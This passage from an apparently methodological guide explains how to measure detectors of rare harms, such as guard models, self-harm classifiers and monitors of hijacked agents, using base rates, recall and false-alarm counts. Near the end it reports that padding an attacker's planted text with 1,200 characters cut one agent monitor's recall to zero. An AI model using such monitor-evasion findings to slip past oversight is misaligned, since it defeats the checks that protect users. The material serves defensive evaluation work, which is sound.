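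|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 93% | 0.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 87% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 93% | 0.7% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 82% | 0.2% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because some of the benchmarks use harmless items that look harmful. Some of the misses are also harms that a model wasn't built to detect. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the benchmarks cover many more.

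Hu also compared six general-purpose models by expected loss, (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When at most 5% of items are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss, although it misses 54% of harmful items. At lower base rates, the comparison should also include flagging nothing. When 0.05% of items are harmful, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than using OLMo unless a miss is more than about 430 times as bad as a false alarm.

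F1 on public benchmarks is still usually the main result reported for a new guard model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main metric, but also reports that the model wrongly flags 3.0% of harmless documents, charts and diagrams. Reporting this rate is useful because F1 can hide large differences in false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have almost identical F1 scores, 84.91 and 84.83, but WildGuard wrongly flags 23% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", while LLaDA-Guard flags substantially fewer.

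*CT0* (2026) reports a precision of 98.4% for a system that sends uncertain requests to a second, slower classifier. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, of which the system flagged 14.8%. If only 0.05% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.3%. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary ones would cause fewer false alarms. But even if the system had flagged none of the 210, the test could not have shown a false positive rate below about 1.4%.

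*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) handles this problem better. A software company commissioned the study, which tested a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. On English messages about payment scams, the service caught 84.9% of harmful cases and flagged none of about 115 harmless ones, so its precision on the test set was 100%. Tuzhykov then recalculated precision using the highest false positive rate and lowest recall within their confidence intervals. It would be 19.5% at a base rate of 1% and about 1.2% at a base rate of 0.05%.

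Companies sometimes publish only a change in how often a detector acts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier diverts about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no recall figure. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, without giving a number.

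A low false-positive rate means little unless recall is reported with it. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners that detect malicious add-on files for coding agents. One rival scanner wrongly flagged 0.73% of harmless files, compared with SkillGate's 1.13%, but caught only 18% of the malicious ones.

### Defining the harm and the unit

Suppose a team is testing a detector of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The base rate of about 0.05% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, but the detector's results below are invented.

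The team has to decide which messages count before collecting any. One difficult case is a user who writes that a friend may be about to attempt suicide. In *SITO*, the screening service caught 95.1% of messages from people causing harm but only 63.6% of reports by third parties that someone else was in danger or being harmed. Including those reports lowers its overall recall from 93.8% to 91.1%. (Tuzhykov notes that the service offers settings for such reports, which the main test did not use.)

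A public benchmark may use a different definition from the team's own. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Bluesky's full moderation policy to Llama Guard, which still did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from, probably because it had been trained on a different set of categories.

The team should count a detector's errors in the same unit that its flags act on. If each flag sends one message to a more careful model, the team should count errors per message. If a flag alerts a parent, it should count errors per user, because one person's messages give the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. Some harms also can't be detected from a single message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which usually no one message reveals the user's intent, although the conversation as a whole can.

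### Freezing the detector

The team should fix the detector's version, prompt and threshold before it sees any test results, because even trivial changes to a prompt can affect accuracy. The models Hu tested answered A to flag an item and B to pass it. With those labels, OLMo missed 80% of immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the letters, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

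To choose the threshold, the team needs separate data with a realistic mix of messages. If it calibrates the scores on a balanced set, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only about 0.4% when the base rate is 0.05%.

The test should also evaluate the decision that triggers an action, because a detector can rank cases well and still have a poor threshold. On English messages about gambling harm, the service that Tuzhykov tested gave every harmful case a higher risk score than every harmless one, for an AUROC of 1.000, but it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. The team should also repeat its test, because decisions can vary between runs. When Tuzhykov ran the same version of the service three times, 3.2% of all cases got a different decision at least once.

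### Measuring recall

The team would need to review about 800,000 randomly sampled messages to find 400 true cases, so it collects them from several sources, such as user reports, clinicians' searches and other detectors. It must not rely on cases that its own detector found, since those would make recall look nearly perfect.

| Kind of message | True cases | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
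| Explicit statement | 200 | 194 | 97% | 94–99% |
| Indirect hint | 140 | 118 | 84% | 77–89% |
| Concern about someone else | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |
| All | 400 | 360 | 90% | 87–93% |

Overall recall depends on how many cases of each kind the team collected. If indirect hints make up 60% of real cases and the other two kinds 20% each, recall is 86%. That falls outside the 87–93% interval because the interval accounts only for chance, not for an unrepresentative collection.

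Synthetic cases can fill gaps, but they may be too easy. Most of the messages in *SITO* came from two families of language models, and the screening service caught 93.6% of harmful messages written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini. It caught only 67.9% of the 28 harmful messages written by Qwen, which Tuzhykov had held out as a check. The small sample makes the size of the gap very uncertain, but the gap is a good reason to report recall on real and synthetic cases separately.

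### Measuring false alarms

A useful test of a rare-harm detector needs at least 30,000 harmless messages. By the rule of three, a detector that flags none of them has a false positive rate below 0.01%, with 95% confidence.

A larger test takes less work than it sounds, because people can skip most of the messages that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose the detector runs on a million random messages and flags 550, and reviewers judge 450 of those to be true cases. The false positive rate is then 0.01%, and precision is 82%, give or take three percentage points. Reviewers should see the flagged messages mixed with some unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.

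The same test gives a rough estimate of the base rate. If the detector finds 90% of true cases, 450 hits imply about 500 cases in the million messages, or 0.05%. If it finds only 70% of true cases in real traffic, the estimate rises to about 643. Checking a sample of the unflagged messages, weighted towards those with high scores, can show whether the recall measured on the collected cases is plausible.

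Hard negatives should be tested separately. If the detector flags 60 of 1,000 hard negatives, its false positive rate on them is 6%. The precision formula should use the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because using the 6% would give a precision of 0.7% instead of the measured 82%. The 6% helps predict how precision will change when hard negatives become more common. If they cause all of the false alarms and their share of traffic triples from its present 0.17%, precision will fall to 60%.

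Easy examples can be just as misleading. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a detector flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks. It flagged none of the coding or mathematics prompts in two of them, but 3–6% of the everyday instructions in another, so the average depends on how many coding and mathematics benchmarks the researchers included. A good result on one set of harmless prompts also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), detectors that read a model's internal activations rarely blocked harmless prompts on one benchmark, but that low rate did not hold for harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

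### Precision over a range of base rates

The team may not know the base rate where someone else will use the detector, so it should publish precision for several. With a recall of 90%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |

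At a base rate of 0.05%, the three false positive rates produce about 10,000, 1,000 and 100 false alarms per million messages. Reviewers will probably find it easier to plan their work from these counts than from precision.

Publishing the counts behind every rate also lets readers catch mislabelled metrics. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation systems on 68 real chatbot failures and 68 corrected versions. Its table gives one system, LLM Guard, a false positive rate of 40%. But according to the counts in the same table, LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, which is 51%. The 40% is the share of its flags that were wrong, or one minus precision.

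A correct flag may still come too late to help. Ho and colleagues propose counting an attack as prevented only if the intended victim has not yet complied, and comparing the result with an undefended group, since some attacks fail anyway. They also propose reporting how long before the victim's decision the warning arrived. A test of a detector for suicidal intent could similarly measure how quickly a flagged person gets a safer reply or a call, and whether that improves the person's outcome.

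### Metrics for each job

The worked example is about acting on single messages. Other jobs need different metrics.

| Job | Main metric | Companion metric | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on single items | Recall at the frozen threshold, for each kind of case | False alarms per day and precision at the real base rate | Choosing the threshold with the best F1 |
| Estimating how common a harm is | Rate corrected for the detector's errors, with an interval | False positive rate on the same traffic | Publishing the flag rate as the true rate |
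| Comparing detectors | Recall at the same affordable false positive rate | Interval for the difference, using the same items | Comparing precision or F1 across test sets with different base rates |
| Auditing many values | Precision and recall for each value, with the number of true cases | Macro F1, with its formula | Assuming that a good average means every value does well |

A study that uses a detector to estimate a rate should report both the corrected rate and how much the correction changed it, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the detector's assumed error rates.

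### Where advice conflicts

Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations for detectors of hijacked agents. Most of them apply to the worked example too.

| Recommendation | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Report AUROC, average precision adjusted to stated attack rates, and precision at a fixed threshold | Precision matters most once the threshold is frozen |
| State the mix of harmless items, and give error rates for each kind of case | The same |
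| Report how many of an agent's tools are new to the detector, and test it with many new ones | Test new products, languages and slang |
| Fix thresholds without using test data | The same |
| Compare with a simple detector based on words, and alter cues that attackers control | Try misspellings and indirect wording |
| When a detector fails on a new benchmark, check whether one trained there succeeds | Useful for finding out why recall fell |
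| Test released monitors by the same rules, using their own decisions | The same |

Results from Abbasi and colleagues show why the less familiar recommendations matter. A neural network that reads the sequence of tools had an AUROC of 0.936 when every tool was known. When all the tool names were hidden, its AUROC fell to 0.674, below the 0.830 of a simpler classifier that never used tool names. In another test, the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text, and the network's recall fell from 68% to zero. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

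The recommended attack rates are 1% to 10%, partly because the test pool was too small for lower ones. Precision measured at a 1% attack rate would be far too high for a harm with a base rate of 0.05%, so the range has to change with the harm. Abbasi and colleagues include hard negatives when they calculate precision and state their share, whereas Ho and colleagues would base precision on typical traffic. Typical traffic is the better choice when the team can sample it. Otherwise, the team can report precision for several mixes to show how much the figure depends on the guessed mix.

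Hu defends balanced test sets by arguing that a test with only harmful items would reward a model for flagging everything. This is a good reason to include harmless items, and the ratio of harmful to harmless items doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate. But 100 harmless items per benchmark are far too few to measure the low false positive rates that a detector of rare harms needs.

The hardest conflict is between a full table and a single headline number. People choosing among dozens of detectors want a ranking, and Hu ranks them by macro F1 while warning that it doesn't show which errors a model makes. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4 mini have macro F1 scores of 0.863 and 0.853, but Qwen misses 9% of harmful items, while GPT-5.4 mini misses 19% and raises about half as many false alarms. A better headline for a rare harm is recall at a stated false positive rate, with the full table below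 it. For the invented detector, the headline would be "finds 90% of collected cases, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless messages".

### Cost and retesting

The worked evaluation requires people to read about 2,500 messages: 400 true cases, 1,000 hard negatives, 550 flagged messages and 550 unflagged ones. If two people read every message and each spends a minute on it, the reading takes a little over 80 hours of their combined time. Finding the true cases and settling disagreements takes additional time.

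The resources needed to run a detector on a million messages vary widely. The fast classifier in *CT0* takes about 8 milliseconds per request, so it would finish in just over two hours. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that its models, which reason from a written policy, can need a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Computing costs can determine whether a detector is practical. Cunningham and colleagues say that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to computing costs, which limited their use.

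Testers also have to measure how much computation a two-stage system uses on real traffic. The system in *CT0* sent about 34% of requests to the slower classifier, but more than 90% of those in the test were harmful. The share could be very different when nearly all requests are harmless.

The team should repeat the tests whenever the detector, the policy or the product changes. This can happen often, as with the service in *SITO*, which had new releases almost daily during the study. A change in policy may also make old labels wrong. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, it first rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, so some requests that had counted as correct flags may now count as false alarms. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. Running the old and new detectors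 on the same freshly labelled messages makes their scores comparable.

Between full tests, a daily count of flags gives early warning that something has changed, but it cannot show that the detector still works. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset thresholds for agents with unfamiliar tools, bringing the number of alerts back to its earlier level. This reduced the logistic regression's false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the neural network found only 12–27% of the attacks after the same adjustment.
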